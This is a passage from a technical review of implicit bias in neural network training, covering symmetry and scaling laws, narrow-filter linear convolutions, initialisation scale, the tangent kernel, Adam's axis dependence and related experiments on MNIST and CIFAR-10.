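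Their theory concerns linear regression in which the true predictor is invariant but some input orientations are more common than others. With more training points than input dimensions and no penalty on the weights, augmentation always lowers the expected error. For 10 training points with four entries each and label noise of variance σ², adding all swapped copies lowers the expected error from 0.8σ² to 0.5σ², because the invariant predictor has only three free numbers to estimate. With fewer training points than dimensions, augmentation can raise the error, because a non-invariant entry or combination of entries may closely track an invariant one, and augmentation makes the non-invariant one useless for prediction.

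### Built-in symmetry with large data and compute

If a network can learn a symmetry from enough examples, building the symmetry in may help only when data are scarce. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this on simulated collisions of rigid objects. They compared a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with a similar one equivariant to rotations, reflections and translations in space. They varied the training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and gave both networks practically unlimited data.

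At every compute budget, the equivariant transformer had about half the loss of the standard one. Both losses fell as a power of the compute, with fitted exponents of 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the experiment gives no evidence that the advantage grows or disappears with more compute. At an exponent of 0.268, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss.

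That factor measures arithmetic operations, not training time. Brehmer and colleagues found that two networks with the same nominal operation count could differ by as much as a factor of ten in training time, and that the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. Slower code could therefore cancel most of the gain.

When they limited the data instead and held compute fixed, the standard transformer did much worse than the equivariant network. Augmentation closed this gap when training made thousands of passes over a small dataset. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network kept its advantage.

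Ngo and Ravanbakhsh report a larger effect in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025). They trained networks on up to 34 million molecular structures to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. In their experiments, the scaling-law exponent depends on the architecture, so the advantage grows with scale.

| Architecture | Exponent for compute | Exponent for data | Loss left after 10 times the compute |
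|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.14 | 0.31 | 72% |
| EGNN (equivariant, vectors) | 0.17 | 0.39 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC (distances and angles) | 0.26 | 0.50 | 56% |
| eSEN (equivariant, higher-order features) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 40% |

Neither augmentation nor an additional loss term computed on five rotated copies of each molecule changed the compute exponent of the unconstrained network. The loss term also made each training step use about six times as much compute. When the network was trained on one percent of the data, repeated 100 times, augmentation prevented overfitting and restored the exponent of 0.14, but the gap to eSEN kept widening as compute increased.

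It is less clear that symmetry alone causes the differences, because the four architectures also differ in how many atoms each computation combines and in how they represent geometry. Within eSEN, raising the order of the features from 2 to 4 improved the exponent, although the network respects the same rotations at either setting, so some of the advantage comes from richer features. Brehmer and colleagues matched their two transformers more closely, which makes their constant factor the better estimate of what symmetry contributes, though only for one task. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers, which became unstable in their setting, and kept every model small enough for a single GPU.

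Some prominent systems have dropped the constraint. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had rotation and translation symmetry built into the part that places the atoms. Joshi's *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?* describes how its successor, AlphaFold 3, replaced this with a simpler transformer and data augmentation. Joshi expects current hardware to favour transformers in the near term because they are easier to scale. The two AlphaFold systems differ in many other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the built-in symmetry.

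*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) makes a more direct comparison on the same kind of task that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh studied. It reports that networks without built-in rotational symmetry, trained on large datasets, match leading equivariant ones in accuracy and speed, and can be more efficient in use. Matching them on practical tasks sometimes required small changes to the evaluation procedure, and further tuning of either kind of network could change the comparison. These results are consistent with the measured exponents, because a well-designed unconstrained network can match an equivariant one at a given size even if a simpler unconstrained one falls behind as both grow. The paper also tested networks that predict forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy, which removes a different physical constraint. These networks often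 did worse on practical tasks even when their test error was equal or lower.

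## Linear convolutions with narrow filters and several channels

The linear convolutional networks discussed so far had filters as wide as the input. Practical image networks use filters that cover only a few positions, often 3×3 pixels of a much larger picture, and apply many of them in parallel. *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar, 2021) shows how narrow filters and multiple channels change the induced regulariser R(β) of a two-layer linear network. The first layer slides a filter with K weights around a ring of D positions, and the second layer has a free weight at every position. Even with K = 1 the network can produce any predictor β, so the filter width affects only how large R(β) is for each predictor.

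### One weight, two weights, all the weights

With K = 1 the filter is a single number u that scales the whole input. The convolution also divides by √D, so the final weights must equal √D·β/u. The sum of squared weights is u² + D·‖β‖²/u², and the best choice of u gives

R(β) = 2√D·‖β‖.

This is a constant times the Euclidean norm of β, so it weights all frequencies equally. At full width, K = D, the penalty is twice the sum of the absolute Fourier coefficients |β̂[k]|, as derived earlier.

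For a filter with two weights c_0 and c_1, the squared size of the Fourier coefficient at frequency k is

|ŵ[k]|² = (c_0² + c_1²)·(1 + α·cos(2πk/D))/D, with α = 2c_0c_1/(c_0² + c_1²).

The number α is 1 when the two weights are equal, −1 when they are opposite and 0 when one of them is zero. Since β̂[k] is the product of the two layers' coefficients, the final layer has to supply β̂[k]/ŵ[k]. Giving both layers the same length then leads to

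R(β) = 2√D·√S, where S is the smallest value, over α between −1 and 1, of the sum over k of |β̂[k]|²/(1 + α·cos(2πk/D)).

At α = 1 or −1, a denominator can be zero, in which case we take the limit. A positive α lowers the penalty on frequencies near 0 and raises it on those near D/2, and a negative α does the reverse.

The argument for full width treated each frequency separately, which is possible only if the filter can have any coefficient at any frequency. A narrow filter has only K weights to set its D coefficients. For instance, on the ring of four with K = 2, |ŵ[1]|² is always the average of |ŵ[0]|² and |ŵ[2]|², so the filter cannot pass frequency 0 and block frequency 1. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) makes the same point about filters with three weights, whose coefficients, as a function of frequency, are a constant plus one cosine and one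 sine wave, and so cannot change quickly from one frequency to the next. On a ring of 32 positions, for example, the factor 1 + cos(2πk/32) falls only from 2 at frequency 0 to 1.98 at frequency 1.

The final weights can still remove a frequency that the filter lets through, but doing so lowers the penalty less than it would with a full-width filter. The predictor (0.2, 0.1, −0.2, −0.1), which contains only frequencies 1 and 3, has a penalty of 0.89 at full width and 1.26 at widths 1 and 2.

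### A smoothed classifier

Now let the only training point be x = (2, 1, 0, 0), with label +1. For a fixed α, the cheapest β with output 1 has coefficients proportional to (1 + α·cos(2πk/4))·x̂[k], and the sum under the square root comes to 1/(‖x‖² + α·s). Here s is the inner product of x with its copy shifted by one place, (0, 2, 1, 0), so s = 2 and the sum is 1/(5 + 2α). It is smallest at α = 1, where the two filter weights are equal and the first layer simply adds neighbouring entries. The predictor is then proportional to 2x plus the copies of x shifted one place each way:

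(4, 2, 0, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 2) + (0, 2, 1, 0) = (5, 4, 1, 2).

Dividing by 14 makes the output on x equal to 1. Yun and colleagues' theorem for two-layer networks with one training point shows that gradient flow reaches this direction from suitable starting weights. The theorem covers filters of any width, and in general the filter converges to the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the K shifted copies of x. The table shows the result for each width.

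| Filter width | Predictor learned | Penalty | Output on x shifted one place | Output on x shifted two places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.40, 0.20, 0, 0) | 1.79 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.36, 0.29, 0.07, 0.14) | 1.51 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.31, 0.22, 0.24) | 1.43 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 4 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |

With a filter of width 1, the network learns a multiple of x, which is the maximum-margin classifier. With a full-width filter, it learns a classifier that keeps only frequency 0, where x has its largest Fourier coefficient. Intermediate widths give smoothed versions of x. The width-1 network outputs +0.2 on the input (1, −1, 0, −1) and the width-2 network outputs −0.07, so one extra filter weight changes the predicted label.

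The smoothing develops during training. If the filter starts at (2a, 0) and the final weights start at zero, the second filter weight grows from 0.18 times the first at rescaled time τ = 1 to 0.82 times at τ = 5 and 0.98 times at τ = 10.

The sign of s determines whether a width-2 network is biased toward low or high frequencies. If neighbouring entries of x mostly agree, s is positive and the network smooths. If s is negative, the best α is −1 and the predictor is proportional to 2x minus the two shifted copies. For the training point (2, −1, 0, 0), the predictor is (5, −4, 1, −2)/14, which has no constant part. It outputs −0.64 on the training point shifted by one place, whereas the maximum-margin classifier outputs −0.4, so the wider filter increases the error on shifted inputs here.

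For the running example (3, 1, −1, −1), s is zero. Every α then gives the same penalty, and if the final weights start at zero, the filter keeps its starting direction throughout training. A filter that starts at (1, 0) leads to x/12, and one that starts at (1, 1) leads to (6, 4, −2, 0)/24. The solution depends on the starting weights even after unlimited training.

### How strong the preference is at other widths

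The width-2 formula still contains a minimisation over α, and the best α solves a polynomial equation whose degree grows with D. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider a closed formula unlikely. Wider filters add more unknowns of the same kind. Yun and colleagues found no commonly used norm that describes the widths between 1 and D.

There are useful bounds, however. No Fourier coefficient of a filter with K weights can exceed √(K/D) times the filter's length, so the final weights must have a length of at least √(D/K)·‖β‖ divided by the filter's. This gives

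2√(D/K)·‖β‖ ≤ R(β) ≤ 2√D·‖β‖.

A constant predictor reaches the lower bound, and a predictor with a single non-zero entry reaches the upper one. Among predictors of the same length, the largest penalty is therefore √K times the smallest. For an image of 28×28 pixels, this factor is 28 with full-width filters and 3 with 3×3 filters. Narrow filters greatly weaken the preference for few frequencies, but it disappears completely only at width 1.

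### A small window without a shared filter

In a narrow convolution, each hidden unit receives only a few inputs, and all units use the same weights. In *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021) give a formula for the effect of restricting the inputs alone, in a two-layer linear network without shared weights. The formula splits β into a sum of vectors, one per hidden unit, each non-zero only at that unit's inputs. The penalty is twice the smallest possible sum of the vectors' lengths over all such splits.

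Suppose each of four hidden units has its own weights and receives two neighbouring entries on the ring. On the point (2, 1, 0, 0), each unit's contribution grows at a rate proportional to the length of the part of the input it receives. The contribution of the unit that receives (2, 1) outgrows the others, and the network learns (0.4, 0.2, 0, 0). With the same windows and a shared filter, the result was (5, 4, 1, 2)/14. Windows without a shared filter therefore confine the predictor to one place, and sharing the filter spreads it out.

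Dai and colleagues also consider a network with one hidden unit for every set of k inputs. For k = 1 this is the diagonal network, and when k equals the number of inputs it has the same penalty as the fully connected network. Increasing k therefore weakens the bias toward sparse predictors. Widening a shared filter, by contrast, strengthens the bias toward predictors with few frequencies.

### More filters, same penalty

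A channel is the output of one filter. A layer with C filters, each with its own final weights, has C times as many weights as a layer with one filter. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that for inputs with a single channel, such as greyscale images, C has no effect on the induced regulariser for filters of any width.

At each frequency k, the products of the filter and final coefficients, summed over the channels, must equal β̂[k]. The smallest possible sum of squared magnitudes of the final coefficients is then |β̂[k]|²/P[k], where P[k] is the sum of |ŵ[k]|² over all the filters. The penalty depends on the filters only through P, so extra channels could lower it only if several filters together had a P that no single filter of the same width could match.

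Their key lemma rules this out by showing that some single filter always has the same P as several filters together. For example, the filters (1, 1) and (1, 0) together have the same P as the single filter (1.62, 0.62). In both cases the squared weights add up to 3 and the products of neighbouring weights add up to 1, and at width 2 these two numbers determine P. For wider filters there seems to be no formula for the combined filter, so the proof shows that it exists by treating the weights as coefficients of a polynomial. The roots of the polynomial that represents P come in pairs z and 1/z, and the combined filter takes one root from each pair. This also works for roots of absolute value 1, because P is a sum of squares, so every filter's polynomial must be zero at such a root, and the root occurs an even number of times.

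Jagadeesan and colleagues use the lemma to compute R by solving a semidefinite program, which minimises a linear quantity over matrices without negative eigenvalues, under linear constraints. They stack all the weights into one matrix with a column per channel and multiply it by its transpose to get a matrix Z. The sum of squared weights and the entries of β are both linear in Z, and C enters only as an upper limit on the rank of Z. Without that limit the problem is convex, and standard software can solve it. Its minimum still equals R, because the lemma turns any solution into one of rank 1 with the same sum of squared weights.

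So R is a norm at every width, and one can compute it exactly. According to Jagadeesan and colleagues, earlier work by Pilanci and Ergen had shown independence from C only above a threshold that can be as large as the dataset. These results are all for two-layer networks. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) notes that the penalty of a fully connected linear network is not convex beyond two layers, and the same holds for full-width convolutions, so a convex program is unlikely to give the answer for deep networks with narrow filters.

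### Colour images

With several input channels, such as red, green and blue, the predictor is a matrix with one column per colour. A single filter has K weights for each colour and, together with its final weights, can produce only matrices of rank K or less. A network with C output channels can therefore produce every predictor only if K·C is at least the number of colours (or D, if that is smaller). With K = 1 and one output channel, for instance, the network must use the same spatial pattern for all three colours, apart from scale. The number of output channels thus limits which functions the network can produce, as well as affecting the preference among them.

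Once there are enough channels, the penalty again stops depending on their number. At width 1 it is 2√D times the nuclear norm of the matrix, which favours low rank. At full width, where one channel is enough, it is

2 · the sum over k of √(the sum over the colours of |β̂[k]|²),

which is called a group-sparse norm because it groups the colours at each frequency. Once one colour uses a frequency, the others can use it at a reduced price. Dai and colleagues proved that the same grouping occurs across the outputs of a full-width network with several outputs, at any depth.

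For example, if two colours on the ring of four both have the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2, which contains only frequencies 1 and 3, the penalty is 5.66 at width 1 and 4 at full width. Shifting the pattern by one place in the second colour raises the width-1 penalty to 8, because the two columns are no longer proportional. The full-width penalty stays at 4 because the frequencies are the same. If both colours instead have the pattern (1, 0, 0, 0), the penalty is 5.66 at either width.

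For widths in between, Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that the penalty is constant once C is at least K times the number of colours. They conjecture that C only needs to be at least the number of colours. For colour images and 3×3 filters, the proof therefore covers networks with 27 or more channels, and the conjecture would extend this to 3 or more.

### Tests on digits and photographs

Because gradient descent does not always reach the smallest penalty, Jagadeesan and colleagues also tested whether trained networks follow the theory. They trained two-layer networks to distinguish handwritten 0s and 1s from MNIST, using 128 images of 28×28 pixels. They started from very small weights and trained with the exponential loss until it reached 10⁻⁶. They then rescaled the weights so that the smallest correct output was 1 and recorded the sum of their squares, which is an upper bound on the penalty.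 The table gives means over ten runs for the linear networks and medians over five for networks with ReLU units and no bias terms.

| Filter | Linear, 4 channels | Linear, 8 channels | ReLU, 1 channel | ReLU, 8 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 10.28 | 10.28 | 11.41 | 11.42 |
| 3×3 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 5.16 | 5.16 |
| 8×8 | 3.30 | 3.29 | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| 16×16 | 3.10 | 3.11 | 3.79 | 3.74 |
| 28×28 | 2.77 | 2.72 | 3.52 | 3.50 |

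Filter width makes a large difference, while the number of channels makes almost none. The linear predictors looked the same for one, two and four channels, except at full width, where several predictors probably share the smallest penalty. The predictors' Fourier coefficients were not sparse with 1×1 filters, somewhat sparse with 3×3 filters and very sparse with 28×28 filters.

The agreement in the ReLU networks goes beyond the theory, which covers only linear networks. Adding bias terms did not change the pattern; with 3×3 filters the sum was 4.95 for every number of channels. Some runs failed, though the medians do not show it. In one set of five runs with 1×1 filters, four ended at 11.4 and one at 109.5. Jagadeesan and colleagues attribute the 109.5 to a stationary point that is not a minimum.

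Training had also not finished. Direct minimisation gives 9.32 for 1×1 filters and 2.10 for full-width ones, so the trained linear networks were still about 10 and 30 percent above the minimum. (The paper assigns these two values the other way round, which cannot be right, because a trained full-width network already reached 2.72.)

A further experiment used 112×112 images that were blank except for a digit in the top left corner. With small filters, the predictor stayed near that corner. As the filters grew, it spread until repetitions of a pattern covered the whole image, even though the blank area could not help the classification.

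The colour-image experiments used linear networks and images of automobiles and dogs from CIFAR-10. The training set had 256 images according to the paper's appendix and 512 according to its main text.

| Output channels | 1×1 | 3×3 | 8×8 | 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246.0 | 215.2 | 202.3 | 131.2 |
| 2 | 246.3 | 182.8 | 168.4 | 124.7 |
| 3 | 246.0 | 182.8 | 165.3 | 123.6 |
| 8 | 245.6 | 182.8 | 164.9 | 123.6 |

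The values hardly change from three channels on, as the conjecture predicts, and with 3×3 filters two channels are enough. In the 1×1 column, the network with one output channel has the same sum as the others, which is more surprising because it cannot produce most predictors. This is probably because the nuclear norm favours a single pattern shared by all three colours, which one channel can provide. Padding the image edges with zeros instead of wrapping them around gave similar results for 3×3 filters, with a sum of 225.6 for one channel and about 191 for two or more.

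*Minor First, Major Last* (2026) tested a deeper linear network with two layers of 3×3 filters, each with 32 channels, and a fully connected final layer. Its training data came from a single synthetic image made of waves, in which the high frequencies were strongest. Under plain gradient descent, the same band of frequencies dominated the predictor at every starting scale.

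## Starting weights, optimiser and training time

The solution that training finds depends on the starting weights, the optimiser and the length of training as well as the architecture. In the classification theorems for linear networks, the scale of the starting weights does not affect the solution, but only because training goes on forever and the weights grow without limit. In regression with squared error, the weights settle at finite values that depend on where they started.

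### One framework for several architectures

Yun and colleagues study this dependence in a model that covers diagonal, convolutional and fully connected linear networks. For two layers, the output is v_1ᵀ·M(x)·v_2, where v_1 and v_2 contain the weights of the two layers and M(x) is a matrix that is linear in the input x. In a diagonal network, M(x) has the entries of x on its diagonal. In a convolutional network, its rows are shifted copies of x, one for each filter weight. In a fully connected network, it consists of copies of x arranged in blocks. Deeper networks need an array with one index per layer instead of a matrix.

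In both diagonal networks and full-width convolutional networks, M(x) splits into the same components for every input and only their coefficients change, so one calculation covers both architectures. Yun and colleagues point out that a designer could also choose the coordinates in which the predictor should be sparse, then build a network whose M(x) splits in those coordinates. The calculation does not apply to narrow filters, because the components of M(x) then change with the input.

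### Regression and the scale of the starting weights

Take the two-layer diagonal network again, with every u_i starting at a and every v_i at zero, and train it to output 1 on x = (3, 1, −1, −1) with squared error. The gradient with respect to β is a multiple of x, as it was for the exponential loss, so β follows the same path as before:

β = (a²/2) · (sinh 6τ, sinh 2τ, −sinh 2τ, −sinh 2τ).

In classification, β moves along this path forever, but in regression it stops when the output reaches 1. If a is large, it stops near the start of the path, where the entries are still in the ratio 3 : 1 : −1 : −1. If a is small, it stops much further along, after the first entry has outgrown the others.

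With several training points, the network converges to the predictor that minimises the following penalty among all those that fit the data:

Q(β) = the sum over i of q(4β_i/a²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

Here arcsinh is the inverse of sinh. Woodworth and colleagues derived this penalty for a closely related network. The slope of q is arcsinh(z/2), so for a single training point the minimum is where arcsinh(2β_i/a²) is proportional to x_i, which gives the formula for the path above. Near zero, q(z) is about z²/4, so large starting weights, which make z small, lead to the shortest solution. For large z, q(z) is about |z|·(log|z| − 1). The logarithm changes slowly, so small starting weights lead to a solution whose sum of absolute values is close to the smallest possible.

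In the convolutional network with the starting filter (2a, 0, 0, 0) and zero final weights, the same penalty applies to the sizes of the Fourier coefficients. For more than one training point, Yun and colleagues prove this only when the inputs are symmetric around their first entry. The table gives the solutions for both networks.

| Starting scale a | Diagonal network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
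| 10 | (0.250, 0.083, −0.083, −0.083) | (0.250, 0.083, −0.083, −0.083) |
| 1 | (0.252, 0.081, −0.081, −0.081) | (0.249, 0.084, −0.085, −0.084) |
| 0.5 | (0.268, 0.065, −0.065, −0.065) | (0.243, 0.086, −0.100, −0.086) |
| 0.1 | (0.321, 0.012, −0.012, −0.012) | (0.211, 0.096, −0.175, −0.096) |
| 0.01 | (0.333, 0.001, −0.001, −0.001) | (0.201, 0.100, −0.198, −0.100) |

At scale a = 10, the two architectures learn the same predictor to three decimals, x/12, which is the bare linear model's solution. The scale must be small for each architecture to find the sparse solution that its own penalty favours.

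In their regression experiment on the point (1, 2), Yun and colleagues trained the three architectures from four random starting directions, at scales 0.01, 0.5 and 1. After 5,000 small steps, every network was close to its predicted endpoint. At scale 0.01 the endpoint depended mostly on the architecture, while at larger scales it also depended noticeably on the starting direction.

In diagonal networks with more than two layers, the relative sizes of the starting weights affect the solution even when all of them are tiny. Suppose all layers but the last start with the same weights, proportional to η_i for entry i, and the last layer starts at zero. As the overall scale shrinks, the penalty approaches the sum of |β_i|/|η_i|^(L−2). In a three-layer diagonal network trained on (3, 1, −1, −1), equal starting weights lead to (1/3, 0, 0, 0), but if the second entry's starting weights are more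 than three times as large as the others, the result is (0, 1, 0, 0). The absolute values appear to the first power at every depth, whereas in classification depth lowers the power to 2/L. In fully connected linear networks, the limit for small starting weights is the shortest solution at any depth, provided the loss goes to zero.

None of these formulas covers ReLU units. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies regression with one or two ReLU units and random inputs of very high dimension. In this setting, gradient descent ends close to the smallest-length weights that fit the data, at a distance of order √(n/V), where n is the number of training points and V is the total variance of the inputs. Earlier work had found that no such rule holds in general for a single ReLU unit and arbitrary data.

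### Large starting weights and the tangent kernel

In a two-layer network with weights of size a, changing the weights by about 1/a is enough to change the output by 1. When a is large, this change is tiny relative to the weights, so the gradient of the output hardly changes during training. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights, a linear model whose features φ(x) are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight.

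Training such a model depends on the inputs only through the inner products K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). K is called the tangent kernel, and it measures how strongly a training step on x changes the output on x′. Training converges to the function with the smallest norm, as defined by K, among those that fit the data. The architecture still influences the result because it determines how K depends on the starting weights, but K stays fixed during training.

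For the two-layer convolutional network with zero final weights, K(x, x′) is the inner product of the two inputs after the starting filter has been applied to them. The filter (2a, 0, 0, 0) only rescales the inputs, so K is proportional to x·x′, and for large a the network learns x/12. If the filter starts at (a, a, 0, 0), K is proportional to the inner product of the inputs' neighbouring-entry averages, and for large a the network learns (6, 4, −2, 0)/24. For small a, both starting filters lead to (0.2, 0.1, −0.2, −0.1). The kernel can weight the frequencies unequally, but its weights do not adapt to the data to favour the most useful frequencies.

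When the filter weights start as independent random numbers of equal variance, every frequency has the same expected weight, whatever the filter width. With many channels, K is then close to a multiple of x·x′, so a linear convolutional network with large starting weights has nearly the same implicit bias as a plain linear model.

Researchers first associated this kernel regime with very wide networks, then found that networks of any width enter it if the starting weights are large enough (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, 2020). In the regression model of Woodworth and colleagues, making the network k times as wide has the same effect as multiplying the starting scale by √k. With squared error, the network can stay close to its linear approximation throughout training. With the exponential loss, it can stay close up to any fixed time, but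 not indefinitely, because the weights keep growing and eventually become large compared with their starting values.

### Classification at realistic accuracy

The exact path for the diagonal network and the training point (3, 1, −1, −1) shows how long a classifier takes to leave the kernel regime. Let s = sinh 2τ. Since sinh 6τ = 3s + 4s³, the output on the training point is 6a²·(s + s³), and the second entry of β is 1/(3 + 4s²) times the first. The exponential loss is exp(−output), so the ratio of these two entries depends only on log(1/loss) divided by a².

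With a = 1, the second entry is still 23 percent of the first at a loss of 0.01, and 15 percent at a loss of 10⁻⁵. The loss would have to fall to about 10⁻³²⁴ before the second entry was 1 percent of the first, and that is less than the smallest positive number that standard 64-bit arithmetic can store. With a = 0.1, the second entry is only 1.4 percent of the first at a loss of 0.01.

The label a network gives a new input can depend on when training stops. The fully connected network labels the earlier input (1, 1, 2, 1) as +1. Suppose the convolutional network starts with the filter (2, 0, 0, 0) and zero final weights. At a loss of 0.01, its predictor, scaled to output 1 on the training point, gives +0.03 on this input, so the two networks agree. At a loss of 10⁻⁵ it gives −0.03, and its final value is −0.2.

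Moroshko and colleagues prove a general version for diagonal networks of any depth L that start with the zero predictor and weights of size α. They let α grow while the final loss shrinks. If log(1/loss) is much smaller than α^L, the network remains in the kernel regime and finds the ordinary maximum-margin classifier. If the two are of the same order, the relevant penalty is the depth-L version of Q, provided the set of support vectors is stable. In that case, the predictor moves from the shortest solution towards the one with the smallest sum of absolute values as training continues. Their simulations show this path, and departures from it when the support vectors change.

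They conclude that networks with moderate starting weights, trained to a realistic loss, match neither the kernel limit nor the sparse limit. Yun and colleagues found the same in a small classification experiment with the points (1, 2), labelled +1, and (0, −3), labelled −1. After two million steps the loss was about 10⁻⁵ or less, but the predictors still depended on their starting weights. For networks trained in practice, the theorems about infinite training therefore describe a tendency of the architecture more than the predictor to expect.

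### Finite steps and random batches

Most of these results assume gradient flow, which takes infinitesimal steps and computes the gradient from all the training data. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, removed both assumptions for regression with diagonal networks of any depth. They proved that gradient descent with small enough steps converges to the solution that gradient flow would reach from slightly different starting weights.

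The difference is easiest to see when both layers have the same positive weights. A step of size η then multiplies each entry of β by (1 − 2ηg)², where g is the gradient for that entry. The logarithm of this factor is about −4ηg − 4η²g². The first term corresponds to gradient flow, and the second always lowers the logarithm of β, as a smaller starting value would. Each step adds an error proportional to η², but covering the same distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the total error is proportional to η. Random batches change the individual gradients, but the argument still holds and the network still converges with probability 1.

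The effect is largest for the entries that move most during training, which are usually those that end up non-zero. It acts as if these entries had started smaller, which makes them slightly more expensive in the penalty, so finite steps do not promote sparsity in this way. (Steps large enough to make some solutions unstable can have a different effect.)

In experiments, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut tried to recover a vector with 100 entries, three of them non-zero, from 20 random measurements. Gradient descent succeeded when the starting weights were small. They also calculated their bound on how far the solution's weighted sum of absolute values could exceed the minimum. The bound grew in proportion to the step size, but this effect was negligible compared with that of the starting scale.

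### Adam and the choice of axes

A different optimiser can have a much larger effect than a different step size. SignGD, a simplified version of Adam, replaces every entry of the gradient with its sign, so all weights move by the same amount. For a bare linear classifier trained on x = (3, 1, −1, −1), every SignGD step is a multiple of (1, 1, −1, −1). The classifier learns (1, 1, −1, −1)/6, whereas with gradient descent it learns x/12. In the two-layer network that convolves over bit flips, gradient descent learns (1, 1, −1, −1)/6 too, so here changing the optimiser has the same result as changing the architecture.

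The new predictor depends on the axes. If we rotate the data so that the training point becomes (√12, 0, 0, 0), SignGD changes only the first entry. Rotating the resulting predictor back gives x/12, not (1, 1, −1, −1)/6. Gradient descent does not depend on the axes for either a linear classifier or a fully connected network.

*How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) shows how much this can matter for a nonlinear network. The data are points in a plane, with one cluster labelled −1 on the horizontal axis and two clusters labelled +1 on the other side, one above the axis and one below. The best possible decision boundary bends around the single cluster. Vasudeva and colleagues had already shown that a two-layer ReLU network learns a straight boundary when trained with gradient descent and a bent one, closer to the optimum, when trained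 with Adam.

DePavia and colleagues rotated the same data by π/32, which is less than six degrees. Adam and SignGD then also learned a straight boundary, which was further from the optimum than gradient descent's. They proved a related result for SignGD with fixed output weights and a simplified loss. For any rotation, however small, there is a data distribution of this kind on which the rotation changes SignGD's bent boundary into the line x_1 = −x_2. Experiments with Adam, finite samples, bias terms and all weights trainable gave similar results.

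They also tested a remedy that estimates the directions in weight space along which the gradient varies most and uses them as Adam's axes. The learned boundary then rotates with the data, and Adam recovers the bent boundary. Adam's advantage over gradient descent in this example therefore depended on how the axes happened to lie relative to the data.

### A fully connected network that starts as a convolutional one

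A fully connected network can start training with the weights of a convolutional network, since a convolutional layer is a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat. *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues, 2019) used this to test whether the convolutional constraint must hold throughout training.

Researchers trained a small convolutional network with three layers of 64 channels on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the data, without data augmentation or weight decay. It reached about 72 percent accuracy on test images. At several points during training, they converted a copy of the network into a fully connected network that computed the same function, then trained that network for another 100 passes with every weight free to change. For comparison, they trained a fully connected network of the same size from ordinary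 random starting weights.

| Starting point of the fully connected network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 57.5% (about 55% elsewhere in the paper) |
| Untrained convolutional network | about 62.5% |
| Convolutional network after about 20 passes | slightly above 72% |
| Fully trained convolutional network | about 72% |

All four networks can represent the same functions, so expressive power cannot explain the gap of about 15 points. The fully connected network has weight settings that reach 72 percent accuracy, but ordinary training does not find them. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) likewise interprets the experiment as evidence that stochastic gradient descent has difficulty reaching the regions of weight space that express convolutions.

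Once there, the networks stayed nearby. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that connections outside the original small patches never contributed more than 8 percent of the weight vector's length in the rewritten networks, compared with about 97 percent in the network with an ordinary random start. The new connections were useless on their own, but they improved accuracy in combination with the old ones if the constraint was released early enough. Accuracy kept rising after the release, so the constraint had not been holding the network in a place it would otherwise have left.

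The comparison between the two untrained starts is the cleanest, because both networks had the same 100 passes of training. It gives a gain of about five points from the starting weights alone. But the two starts differ in the scale of their weights as well as the pattern, and scale alone can change the solution. The networks released later had extra training at a higher learning rate while they were still convolutional, so the experiment does not measure exactly how much of the remaining gain comes from the constraint. d'Ascoli and colleagues note that it is unclear which learning rate would make the comparison between such different networks fair.

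## Nonlinear networks: the separate effects of small filters and shared weights

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, trained networks to reproduce their input, using a single 28×28-pixel image of a handwritten 7. At least two functions do this perfectly. The identity function copies any input, and the constant function always outputs the 7. Every architecture in the study could represent the identity, and training used no weight decay, so the loss favoured neither function.

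All the networks learned to reproduce the 7, but they differed on other images. Shallow fully connected networks produced something like white noise, and six-layer ones mostly produced the 7. Convolutional networks with 5×5 filters and up to five layers copied almost any image, with some errors at the edges. Somewhat deeper ones acted like edge detectors, and 20-layer ones output the 7 for every input.

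The difference remained with more data. After training on 60,000 digits, a ten-layer fully connected network failed to copy patterns that did not look like digits, while a 20-layer convolutional network copied them reasonably well.

When the fully connected network has one linear layer, the white noise arises because gradient steps only add multiples of the training input to the weights, as in the linear classifiers. Training therefore never changes the output on inputs perpendicular to the training input. For example, a network trained to copy (3, 1, −1, −1) gives the same random output on (0, 0, 1, −1) as it did before training. Zhang and colleagues found that the outputs of deeper linear networks tend towards the training image, although these networks can represent the same functions as the one-layer network. This fits the suspicion that depth favours low-rank matrices, because a rank-one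 matrix turns every input into a multiple of a single image.

A convolutional layer gets more information from the same picture, because every patch is a separate example for the shared filter. On the ring of four, a filter that gives weight a to an entry and weight b to its right-hand neighbour copies (3, 1, −1, −1) only if 3a + b = 3 and a − b = 1, so a = 1 and b = 0. This filter copies every input. Here the architecture determines the solution purely by restriction, since only one of the functions it can represent fits the training point.

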